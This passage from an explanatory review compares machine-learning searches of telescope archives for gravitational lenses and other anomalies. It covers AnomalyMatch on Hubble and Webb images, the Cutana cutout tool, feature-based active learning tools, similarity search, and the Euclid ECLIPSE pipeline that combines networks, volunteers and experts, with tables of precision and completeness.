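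One overall percentage would hide differences between types of lenses, however. The search might find nearly every bright arc with a radius of 1 arcsecond and almost none of the faint ones with a radius of 0.4 arcseconds. The test should therefore report completeness separately for different sizes and brightnesses. The estimate of 520 would also hold only if the simulated lenses had the same mix of sizes and brightnesses as the real ones, which is hard to ensure.

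Simulations help little with objects like the 43 that O'Ryan could not classify, because nobody knows what to simulate. O'Ryan could instead inspect 1,000 cutouts chosen at random from places 5,001 to 100,000 in the ranking, which would cover every kind of anomaly. At ten seconds per image, this would take less than three hours. If 50 of the cutouts showed anomalies, that part of the ranking would contain about 4,750 anomalous cutouts, some of them duplicates. The sample would not cover anomalies ranked below 100,000, but it would show whether the search had missed few or many good candidates above that rank.

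## A second search with the same tool, in James Webb images

In May 2026, Julia Dima of the Polytechnic University of Timisoara in Romania and four colleagues, including O'Ryan and Gómez, published a second search with AnomalyMatch. They searched images from the James Webb Space Telescope for gravitational lenses only, and report 58, of which 37 are new. Three of the five had helped to develop AnomalyMatch, so this was not an independent test, but it included several things that the Hubble search lacked, such as grading by more than one person and a list of redshifts.

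### The fields, the cutouts and the labels

Webb, like Hubble, mostly photographs chosen targets, so Dima and colleagues used surveys, which are more likely to contain lenses that nobody had targeted. They took their sources from ASTRODEEP, a set of catalogues that combines five Webb surveys covering about 0.2 square degrees, and from COSMOS-Web, a survey of 0.54 square degrees. They dropped sources without a suitable image on ESA Datalabs and those with a radius below about 0.1 arcseconds. This left 614,015 cutouts, less than 1% of the number in the Hubble search.

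The Webb cutouts were better suited to finding lenses than the Hubble ones. They combined four infrared filters into a colour picture, so an arc could stand out by its colour. Their width was 3.5 times the radius of the source instead of a fixed 7.5 arcseconds, so a large galaxy fitted in the picture. But the cutout of a small galaxy may leave out an arc that lies well away from it.

Dima and colleagues also brightened the faint parts of each image, whereas the Hubble cutouts used a linear scale. They replaced each brightness x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

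MTF(x) = (1 − m)x / [m + (1 − 2m)x]

where MTF stands for mid-tones transfer function and m is the brightness that becomes 0.5. They chose m for each image so that its average brightness became about 0.25. If the average is 0.04, for example, m is 0.11. A faint pixel at 0.02 then rises to 0.14, while a bright one at 0.5 rises only to 0.89. In a file with 256 brightness levels, the faint pixel moves from about level 5 to level 36, which leaves far more levels for the detail in a dim arc.

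The first labels came from the COSMOS-Web Lens Survey (COWLS), in which experts had inspected 42,660 sources by eye and found 419 lens candidates, including 17 described as "spectacular". Of those 17, 11 had suitable images on Datalabs. Dima and colleagues labelled those 11 as anomalies and added 400 nominal images.

They then trained the network in three rounds of 250 steps, with 20,000 unlabelled cutouts per round. After each round they inspected the 1,000 highest-scoring cutouts and added the lenses they found to the training set. The first round covered only ASTRODEEP, and the second added COSMOS-Web. They stopped when the network brought up no new lenses.

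### Why infrared images reach more distant lenses

Because of redshift, visible light from a distant galaxy arrives as infrared. For example, the foreground galaxy in the candidate PRIMER-UDS_44433 has a redshift of 1.39, the highest in the sample measured from a spectrum, so its light has stretched by a factor of 2.39.

| Filter | Wavelength on arrival | Wavelength when emitted |
|---|---|---|
| Hubble F814W | 814 nm | 341 nm (ultraviolet) |
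| Webb F115W | 1,150 nm | 481 nm (blue) |
| Webb F150W | 1,500 nm | 628 nm (red) |
| Webb F277W | 2,770 nm | 1,159 nm (infrared) |
| Webb F444W | 4,440 nm | 1,858 nm (infrared) |

Most lensing galaxies are ellipticals full of old stars, which emit little ultraviolet. The filter used in the Hubble search would therefore show this galaxy only faintly, while Webb's filters record the light that the galaxy's stars emit most strongly. The background galaxy is even further away. Hubble can still detect it if it has many young stars, but may miss it if it is old or dusty. Webb also has a much larger mirror, so its images show faint objects and stay sharp at these longer wavelengths.

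Dima and colleagues give no redshift for the background galaxy in this or any other system, and they made no lens models, so they could not calculate the foreground galaxy's mass. If the foreground galaxy's stars have a velocity dispersion of 250 kilometres per second, the simple lens formula and a standard model of cosmic expansion give an Einstein radius of about 0.36 arcseconds for a background galaxy at redshift 2, and 0.62 arcseconds for one at redshift 3.

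This candidate received only the middle grade because its arc has the same colour as the galaxy. Dima and colleagues nevertheless say its shape makes them confident it is a lens. That seems too strong without a spectrum of the arc, since the colours would probably also match if the arc were part of the galaxy.

The redshifts in the sample come from existing catalogues. The published list marks 37 of the 58 as spectroscopic, although according to the paper's text most of the candidates have no spectrum. The other 21 are photometric, meaning estimated from brightness in several filters. Webb seems to reach further, since fifteen candidates lie beyond redshift 1, but eight of these have the lowest confidence grade, including the two most distant, at photometric redshifts of 2.1 and 2.2.

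### Four graders and 58 candidates

Four experts graded each candidate, and the majority decided, with ties going to the lower grade. The graders were apparently among the paper's authors, but this is still an improvement on the Hubble search, where O'Ryan alone classified the lenses and gave them no grades.

| Grade | Description | Candidates | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clear arc in a different colour from the galaxy, usually with a counter-image | 16 | 9 |
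| B | Plausible, but with no counter-image or an oddly shaped arc | 16 | 10 |
| C | Weak, and possibly not a lens | 26 | 18 |

The abstract's "58 unique gravitational lenses" therefore includes 26 objects that the graders thought might not be lenses at all. Grades A and B together contain 32 candidates, 19 of them new. (In the published list, the column headed "New" is the wrong way round: "False" marks the new candidates. Only this reading matches the totals in the text.)

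To decide which candidates were new, Dima and colleagues searched ESASky, SIMBAD and NED within 0.5 arcseconds of each position, then looked for words about lensing in the titles and abstracts of the papers they found. Every candidate had some earlier literature, but for 37 none of it was about lensing. This is a better test than the one in the Hubble search, because it does not count a galaxy as a known lens just for appearing in a bulk catalogue.

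However, the search radius was very small, so it could easily miss papers that give the position of an arc or the centre of a galaxy cluster. A paper may also list dozens of arcs in a table without linking each one to a database entry. This matters most for Abell 2744, a massive cluster that astronomers have studied for years because it is a powerful lens.

| Field | Cutouts | Candidates | New |
|---|---|---|---|
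| Abell 2744 | 33,460 | 20 | 13 |
| COSMOS-Web and PRIMER | 453,328 | 25 | 13 |
| JADES and NGDEEP | 100,036 | 10 | 8 |
| CEERS | 27,191 | 3 | 3 |

About a third of the candidates come from Abell 2744, which supplied only 5% of the cutouts and is the kind of targeted field that Dima and colleagues wanted to avoid. The 13 new candidates there should be compared with published lists of the cluster's arcs before anyone counts them as discoveries. Excluding them leaves 24 new candidates.

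The COSMOS field is a harder test, because the COWLS experts had already searched much of it by eye. AnomalyMatch found eight new candidates there, two with grade A and six with grade C. The two grade A candidates are a real gain, although the COWLS experts had looked at far fewer sources and may never have inspected those two galaxies.

### Precision and completeness

Dima and colleagues do not calculate either measure, but their numbers allow rough estimates. They found 58 candidates and inspected 1,000 cutouts in the final round, so precision was about 6%, or 3% if only grades A and B count. Some of the 58 came from earlier rounds, so precision for the final list alone could differ slightly.

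This yield can't be compared directly with the Hubble search, in which 88% of the images left after de-duplication showed anomalies. Mergers counted as anomalies in that search but were false positives here. The Webb list also covered a much larger share of its collection, since its 1,000 cutouts were 0.16% of the total, compared with 0.005% for the Hubble list. Looking at about 17 images per candidate is quite manageable when searching for a single rare class.

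Completeness appears to have been low. Ten of the 58 were already among the 419 COWLS candidates. Eleven of the 419 were in the training set, so AnomalyMatch recovered 10 of the other 408, or 2.5%. Some of the 408 had no suitable images on Datalabs. If the share with images was the same as for the spectacular lenses (11 of 17), AnomalyMatch recovered about 4% of the candidates that had images.

This is probably because most of the 419 COWLS candidates are less obvious than the 11 lenses in the training set. Unlike in the Hubble search, the list was long enough, since its 1,000 places could have held all of the candidates. Dima and colleagues trained only on spectacular lenses to keep mistakes out of the labels, and they acknowledge that this may have caused the search to miss subtler ones. Reviewers may also have rejected some COWLS candidates that reached the top 1,000. The figure of 2.5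 to 4% is therefore a poor measure of how many clear lenses the network can find. Dima and colleagues could have measured that by training on six of the 11 spectacular lenses and checking where the other five ranked.

### What has changed in the software

Gómez and colleagues created AnomalyMatch's public code repository in March 2025. An early version of the instructions lists the licence as "ESA permissive", ESA's own licence, and JPEG and PNG as the only supported image formats. By July 2025, the team had added support for TIFF and for FITS, the standard format for astronomical images. FITS files keep the measured brightness of each pixel, without the compression that blurred the Hubble cutouts.

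AnomalyMatch still reduces FITS images to 256 brightness levels before the network receives them, but users can now choose how to stretch the brightness first, for example with a logarithmic scale that preserves faint tails and arcs. Repeating the Hubble search from the original files could therefore recover some of the detail lost in the old cutouts.

The current version also works with any number of filters, as Gómez and colleagues explain in the software's instructions. The pre-trained network was built for three colours, so the program keeps its weights for the first three filters and uses the average of those weights as the starting point for each additional filter. A user can also run a trained network from a script, without the labelling interface, which makes it easier to repeat a search when new images arrive.

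The biggest addition is Cutana, a program that makes the cutouts. Loading stored cutouts had slowed the Hubble search. Gómez, Ruhberg and colleagues (2025), in *Cutana*, describe a faster method designed for ESA's Euclid telescope. Euclid's images come as large tiles, each with thousands of sources. Standard software handles the sources one by one, while Cutana works through them in groups:

1. It reads a catalogue with the position and size of each source and the files that contain it.
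2. It groups the sources by tile.
3. It opens each tile and cuts out its sources in batches.
4. It resizes the cutouts, adjusts their brightness and combines the filters.

A streaming mode passes the cutouts to another program in memory, without saving them to disk. ESA's *Cutana Release v0.2.1* (2025) dates this addition to January 2025. This is evidently a mistake for January 2026, since the paper from November 2025 describes the public release as still pending. ESA's *Cutana*, the software's Python Package Index page, now offers version 0.4.0 for anyone to install.

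AnomalyMatch uses the streaming mode to score a Euclid catalogue directly. Both programs adjust brightness with the same code, which matters because a network trained on images with one brightness stretch could give misleading scores to images with another. Streaming also saves a lot of storage. Euclid's first quick release, Q1, contains about 30 million sources, and cutouts of 256 by 256 pixels would take up about two terabytes per filter even at one byte per pixel.

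In tests on Q1 images, the speedup depended on how many sources shared a tile. The table compares Cutana with Astropy, the standard Python library for astronomy.

| Test | Processor threads or workers | Astropy, cutouts per second | Cutana, cutouts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 sources on 8 tiles, one filter | 1 | 303 | 878 |
| 200,000 sources on 8 tiles, one filter | 4 | 319 | 2,264 |
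| 32,000 sources on 32 tiles, four filters | 1 | 154 | 61 |
| 32,000 sources on 32 tiles, four filters | 4 | 326 | 460 |

With one worker and few sources per tile, Cutana took more than twice as long as Astropy, although Gómez and colleagues claim in the abstract that it was faster in every test. This matters little for a full survey, where every tile has many sources. They also say that Cutana can process all of Q1 in under four hours. That fits the rate of 2,264 per second, which they measured with one filter, so colour cutouts would probably take longer.

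### Is there a Euclid search yet?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published search of Euclid images with AnomalyMatch, although the software has been ready for months. Other groups have searched Euclid data with other tools. For example, *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1). Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration* (2026) describes a lens search over 2,000 square degrees that combined machine classifiers with human inspection.

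At the source density of Q1, those 2,000 square degrees would contain about 950 million sources. Cutana could make single-filter cutouts of them in about five days at its best measured rate, and AnomalyMatch would need about 24 days to score them at the speed of the Hubble search. A team that inspected the same share of the ranking as in the Hubble search would look at about 48,000 cutouts, many of them probably duplicates. The share inspected in the Webb search would come to about 1.5 million cutouts, far too many for a small team to check by eye.

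## How other ways of searching large image archives compare

All searches of large archives end with people looking at pictures, but they differ in how the software chooses the pictures and how many labelled examples it needs beforehand. Some tools need none, while others need many examples of a single kind of object.

### Ranking outliers and learning from ratings

Astronomaly, its successor Astronomaly Protégé, and PineForest all work on features, which are numbers that describe each object. A galaxy's features might include its size, colour and asymmetry. Another program has to produce the features first.

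Astronomaly usually starts by ranking the objects with an Isolation Forest, a large set of random decision trees. Each tree picks a feature at random, splits the objects at a random value, and repeats this on each part until every object is alone. Suppose five galaxies have radii of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 pixels. A random cut between 1 and 50 has a 94% chance of falling between 4 and 50, which isolates the largest galaxy at once and leaves the other four needing more cuts. Astronomaly averages the number of cuts each object needs over all the trees and ranks the objects with the lowest averages first.

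Many of these outliers are image faults or otherwise uninteresting. The user therefore rates some objects from 0 to 5, and a second set of trees learns to predict the ratings from the features. Astronomaly relies mostly on the predicted rating for objects that resemble ones the user has rated, and mostly on the outlier ranking for the rest.

Protégé doesn't need the outlier ranking. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a rating for each object and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. It shows the user objects with high predicted ratings, along with some whose ratings are very uncertain, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one type of object.

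PineForest selects among random trees using labels from the user, who marks each object as an anomaly or as regular. It keeps trees that isolate the anomalies in fewer cuts than the regular objects and replaces the worst trees with new random ones.

Sreejith and Nichol gave the three tools the same features and allowed each 100 labels. They did not test AnomalyMatch, because it learns its own features. One test used 430,431 light curves, which record how an object's brightness changes over time, and the other used 283,354 galaxy images from Euclid.

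| Tool | Variable stars in the first 100 light curves | Merging or disturbed galaxies in the first 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Protégé | 83 | 19 |
| PineForest | 78 | 70 |
| Astronomaly | 38 | 29 |

PineForest's lead on the images is probably too large to be luck. When Sreejith and Nichol looked at the next 100 images without training the methods further, PineForest still led, with 43 disturbed galaxies to Astronomaly's 23 and Protégé's 22.

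For a larger search, Sreejith labelled 10,000 of the Euclid images. Protégé chose the first 1,800, then began to run out of memory on the laptop. Starting from these labels, PineForest chose the other 8,200. This search found the 799 unusual galaxies (8% of the images inspected) that Sreejith later rechecked with Nichol. They kept 29 as lenses or lens candidates. The 12 convincing ones were all already known, but nine of the 17 weaker candidates were missing from the Euclid lens catalogues they checked.

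Sreejith and Nichol did more manual work than the figure of 10,000 suggests. Before the search, they labelled about 16,000 images, the top 5% of an outlier ranking of 326,642, and trained a separate program on them to remove image faults. AnomalyMatch users deal with faults during the search itself.

Sreejith and Nichol did not measure completeness. Their search recovered 19 of the 497 lens candidates in the main catalogue from the same Euclid release, or about 4%. They probably found a higher share of the candidates that were in the 283,354 images they searched, because many of the 497 may not have been in that set.

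Protégé can also search for one kind of object. *The promise of self-supervised and active learning for Strong Lens discovery* used it to look for strong lenses among 3.7 million bright galaxies from the ground-based Kilo-Degree Survey. Inspecting 3,000 galaxies produced 34 good lens candidates, about one in 88. Looking through the galaxies with the most similar features raised the total to 140, of which 81 were new. The search recovered about 22% of the good candidates from earlier searches of the survey.

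The same paper found that lenses tend to lie in crowded regions of feature space. They are rare but not statistical outliers, so a pure outlier ranking is a poor way to find them. It also cites an earlier Astronomaly search that found eight lens candidates but, like the AnomalyMatch search of the Hubble archive, was clearly biased towards mergers. Mergers are much more common than lenses, so they tend to fill the top of any general list of odd galaxies.

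### Searching for pictures that look alike

Similarity search looks for an object's nearest neighbours and can start from a single example. Stein, Blaum and colleagues (2021), in *Mining for strong gravitational lenses with self-supervised learning*, applied it to 76 million galaxy images from the DESI Legacy Imaging Surveys, also taken from the ground.

The network first learned from images without labels. The training program made two altered copies of each image, and the network learned to produce similar lists of numbers for the two copies and different lists for different images. The alterations imitated real differences between astronomical images, such as extra noise, blur and reddening by dust. These alterations suit galaxies better than the operations AnomalyMatch borrowed from everyday photography.

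The trained network turned every image into a list of 2,048 numbers. The similarity of two lists a and b is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. For example, the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0.

Stein and colleagues started from three known lenses and found 83 lens candidates, 53 of them new, in about ten minutes of looking. They then trained a simple classifier on the stored lists. The survey covered nearly 6,000 published lens candidates, but most showed no clear sign of lensing in its images, so the team kept only 1,615 for training and testing. Training took five to ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The team planned to scan about 10,000 of the highest-ranked images at up to a second each,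 and reported 1,192 new candidates in all. They acknowledge that such a quick scan favours obvious lenses.

This method is convenient because its lists can be reused to search for other objects, such as ring galaxies. With AnomalyMatch, each new target requires new labels, more training and another pass over every image. That pass took two and a half days for the Hubble cutouts. But making the reusable lists required a first stage of training that took eight hours on eight GPUs, and the saved images filled 20 terabytes.

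In *Making Euclid VIS Imaging AI-Ready*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid training a network. They took DINOv2, a network already trained on about 142 million images, mostly ordinary pictures from the web, and used it unchanged to turn each of 365,513 Euclid cutouts into a list of 384 numbers.

Xie and colleagues tested four example galaxies for each of four tasks and counted how many of the ten closest matches had the same shape. They found that 82.5% of the matches were right for round and cigar-shaped galaxies, but only 50% for edge-on disks and for spirals. Adding catalogue measurements such as size raised accuracy to as much as 97.5% for edge-on disks but only 55% for spirals. Four examples per task are too few to establish much, but the results give little reason to trust the unmodified network with finer details, such as a faint arc.

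Xie and colleagues also used the lists to pick out 1,681 outliers. Their examples are mostly blank or cut-off images, saturated stars, overlapping sources and noise. They sensibly present the outlier list as a check on image quality, not a catalogue of strange objects.

### Lens finders and the gap between simulated and real images

Teams that want only gravitational lenses can train neural networks on many examples of them. *From simulations to sky* (2026) describes this approach on Euclid's first quick release, Q1, which covers 63 square degrees. Five networks scored 1.09 million objects. Volunteers looked at about 115,000 of these, and experts graded about 7,000. The search, published in 2025, yielded 497 lens candidates.

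Astronomers knew of very few lenses in Euclid images at that point, so the networks had trained on simulated ones, made by adding calculated arcs to real Euclid images. The new lenses later provided real examples for testing one of the networks.

| Test images | Completeness | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated lenses | 92% | 100% |
| Real Euclid lenses | 50% | 24% |

Rarity explains part of the low precision. The search area had about 2,200 ordinary objects for every known lens, and the precision for real images takes that ratio into account. At 50% completeness, a precision of 24% means the network wrongly flagged only about one ordinary object in 1,400. The test set had 30,000 ordinary objects, so the precision estimate depends on about 22 mistakes.

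The fall in completeness needs a different explanation, which may be that the simulated lenses tended to have bright, complete rings, while many real ones have faint, broken arcs. Networks can also learn traces of the simulation that are too subtle for a person to notice. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the simulated objects are known to be lenses, while the 110 real ones were identified as lenses by expert judgment. Even so, the gap is far too wide for a few wrong grades to explain.

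*From simulations to sky* added 387 real lenses and tens of thousands of ordinary Euclid objects to a network's training set. The retrained network should find the same number of lenses in a large survey with about a tenth as many images to inspect. Most of the gain came from the real lenses. Training on real images alone worked better than training on simulations alone, but a mixture worked best, probably because there were few real lenses.

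AnomalyMatch avoids this problem by training only on real images from the archive it searches. However, its user can label only the anomalies that turn up, and most turn up because they resemble images already labeled. Simulations, by contrast, can include a kind of lens that nobody has found yet.

### Volunteers, experts and 68 million galaxies

The search of Euclid's first main data release, DR1, was about 30 times larger. Lines, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A*, report 15,072 good lens candidates over 2,000 square degrees, more than all earlier catalogues combined. They class 6,073 as sure lenses and 8,999 as probable, and list another 9,010 as possible. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, explain how the search worked:

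1. Simple cuts on brightness and compactness reduced about 900 million catalogue sources to 68 million.
2. The team ran early versions of its networks on 200 square degrees. Experts graded the highest-scoring objects and found 1,245 sure or probable lenses, which the team used to retrain the networks.
3. Five networks scored all 68 million objects.
4. Volunteers inspected the best-scoring objects, along with 50,000 chosen at random. In a second round, they graded the most promising.
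5. Experts graded about 30,000 objects.

The second step is the same kind of loop as in AnomalyMatch, with a team of experts instead of one or two people.

The volunteers took part through Space Warps, which gives more weight to the answers of skilled volunteers. If someone has seen n simulated lenses and recognised k of them, the project estimates the chance that this person will recognise a lens as

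(1 + k) / (2 + n)

A newcomer starts at 1/2, and a volunteer who has recognised eight out of eight is at 9/10. The project makes a similar estimate for images that are not lenses. Each answer then changes the odds that an object is a lens:

new odds = old odds × P(answer if it is a lens) / P(answer if it is not)

Every object starts with a 1 in 2,000 probability of being a lens. If a volunteer is right 90% of the time on both kinds of image, a vote for "lens" multiplies the odds by nine. Four such votes raise the probability to about 77%, and a fifth vote against lowers it to about 27%. A newcomer's vote doesn't change the probability. Objects left the first round when their probability fell low enough after at least six votes, or after 25 votes regardless.

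The random images made it possible to estimate completeness, which neither AnomalyMatch search did. Holloway and colleagues also had experts grade samples of objects regardless of the volunteers' scores. They estimate that the search found 73% of the sure lenses in the main search area, with a plausible range of 58% to 81%. The estimate drops to 34% when probable lenses are included. For sure lenses across the whole area, the paper gives 78% in one passage and 81% in another.

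The range is wide because the 50,000 random images contained only about eight lenses that counted. The estimate also assumes the expert grades are correct, although the experts often disagreed. Some were much more generous than others, so the team adjusted each person's grades.

### Why inspection effort is the limit

The networks are now good enough not to be the main obstacle. Lines and colleagues report that, for two of the five networks, experts rejected none of the 1,000 highest-scoring objects. Most of the lenses the search missed were lost later, between the volunteers' second round and the experts' review. The team had to set a high threshold for passing objects to the experts, who could grade only tens of thousands.

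The human workload was already large. Nearly 7,000 volunteers made more than 4.5 million classifications. At five seconds each, these would take over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. An average of ten experts graded each of the 30,000 final objects, so each of the 67 experts gave roughly 4,500 grades on average.

Euclid's full survey will cover 14,000 square degrees and about 1.5 billion galaxies. With the same procedure, each expert would have to give more than 30,000 grades. Lines and colleagues expect the survey to yield over 100,000 good candidates.

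Two other telescopes will add to the images that need searching. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will survey the sky from the ground, and NASA's Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope will take sharp images from space. In November 2026, Holloway and colleagues still described both surveys as forthcoming. Euclid's survey will overlap with Rubin's by 7,000 to 11,000 square degrees and with Roman's wide survey by about 470, so lenses found with one telescope can help train networks for another. This should improve the rankings, but there will still be far more good candidates than experts can grade by eye.

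One remedy is to skip human inspection for the clearest cases. Holloway and colleagues estimate that 74% of the objects with the highest network scores were sure or probable lenses, but that this group included only 21% of all such lenses. Automatic lens models and spectra could help sort the rest. A planned survey, 4SLSLS, should supply spectra for about 10,000 lens candidates.

### What AnomalyMatch gains and gives up

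The table sets the Hubble search beside the others.

| Search | Images ranked | Labels used | Images people inspected | Finds | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyMatch, Hubble | 99.6 million | 3 anomalies and 128 nominal images at first, 1,400 labels at the end | top 5,000 | almost 1,200 anomalies of many kinds | not measured |
| Protégé and PineForest, Euclid | 283,354 | none at first | 10,000, plus about 16,000 to remove faults | 799 unusual objects of many kinds | not measured |
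| Protégé and similarity search, Kilo-Degree Survey | 3.7 million | none at first | 3,000, plus similar galaxies | 140 lens candidates | 22% of known candidates |
| Similarity search and classifier, Legacy Surveys | 76 million | 1 lens per search, 1,615 for the classifier | about 10,000 planned | 1,192 new lens candidates | tested only on known lenses |
| Lens networks, volunteers and experts, Euclid | 68 million | up to about 1,700 real lenses, plus simulations | 300,000 by volunteers, 30,000 by experts | 15,072 lens candidates | 73% of sure lenses in the main area |

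AnomalyMatch's biggest advantage is that a very small team can do so much with it. Two people ranked nearly 100 million images and found many kinds of object in one search. They didn't need simulations, a separate program to measure features, or a crowd of volunteers, and they could change their target halfway through. The Euclid lens search was far more thorough, but it took a large collaboration and looked only for lenses, so ring galaxies counted as false positives.

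The Euclid approach is clearly better for building a large sample of lenses with known completeness. Its graders also separated sure lenses from doubtful ones, which O'Ryan and Gómez did not do in the Hubble search. AnomalyMatch makes more sense when nobody has enough examples to train a dedicated network, or when a few people want to see what an archive contains.

The choice between AnomalyMatch and the feedback tools is less clear. Astronomaly and PineForest start by looking for outliers, so they can bring up an object that resembles nothing the user has labelled. AnomalyMatch does not, so it is more likely to miss something completely new. But the feedback tools can respond only to what their features describe. If those features barely register a faint arc, rating more images will not bring it to the top of the list, whereas AnomalyMatch can adjust its own features to the labels. AnomalyMatch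 also trains on small batches of fixed size, so accumulating labels should not make it run out of memory, as happened with Protégé.

The share of inspected images that were worth finding was 88% for AnomalyMatch after duplicates were removed, about 50% for the Euclid experts and 8% for Sreejith, but these figures are not directly comparable. Sreejith's 10,000 images include everything labelled during training, while the 88% excludes the images that O'Ryan and Gómez looked at during training. The Euclid experts saw only images that the networks and volunteers had already selected. The searches also had different targets, and only two of the three counted mergers as successes.

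A direct test would be fairly easy for lenses. *From simulations to sky* set aside 110 real Euclid lenses and 30,000 random non-lenses, and other teams already use this set to test their lens finders. AnomalyMatch could rank the same images after training on three, 30 and 300 lenses, which would show how many labels it needs to match a dedicated network. Testing it on other anomalies would be harder. According to Sreejith and Nichol, the Euclid shape catalogue has no sufficiently large and consistently labelled sample of any specific type of disturbed galaxy.
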